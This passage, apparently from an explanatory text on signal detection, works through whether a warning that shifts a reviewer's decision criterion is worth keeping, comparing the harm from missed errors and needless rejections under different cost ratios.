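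If only c has moved, the decision depends on whether the reviewer's bias was the problem. The warning in the first table let her catch 8 more errors but made her reject 23 more correct outputs, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 2.9 times as bad as a needless rejection. If a missed error is five times as bad, the best c is about −0.1. The warning moves her there from 0.5, and the total harm from her mistakes falls from 96 to 79. If a missed error is only twice as bad, the best c is about 0.5, where she started. The warning then raises the harm from 48 to 55, and the department should drop it, even though she catches a third more errors. Giving her the source documents instead would lower the harm to 58 in the first case and 28 in the second.
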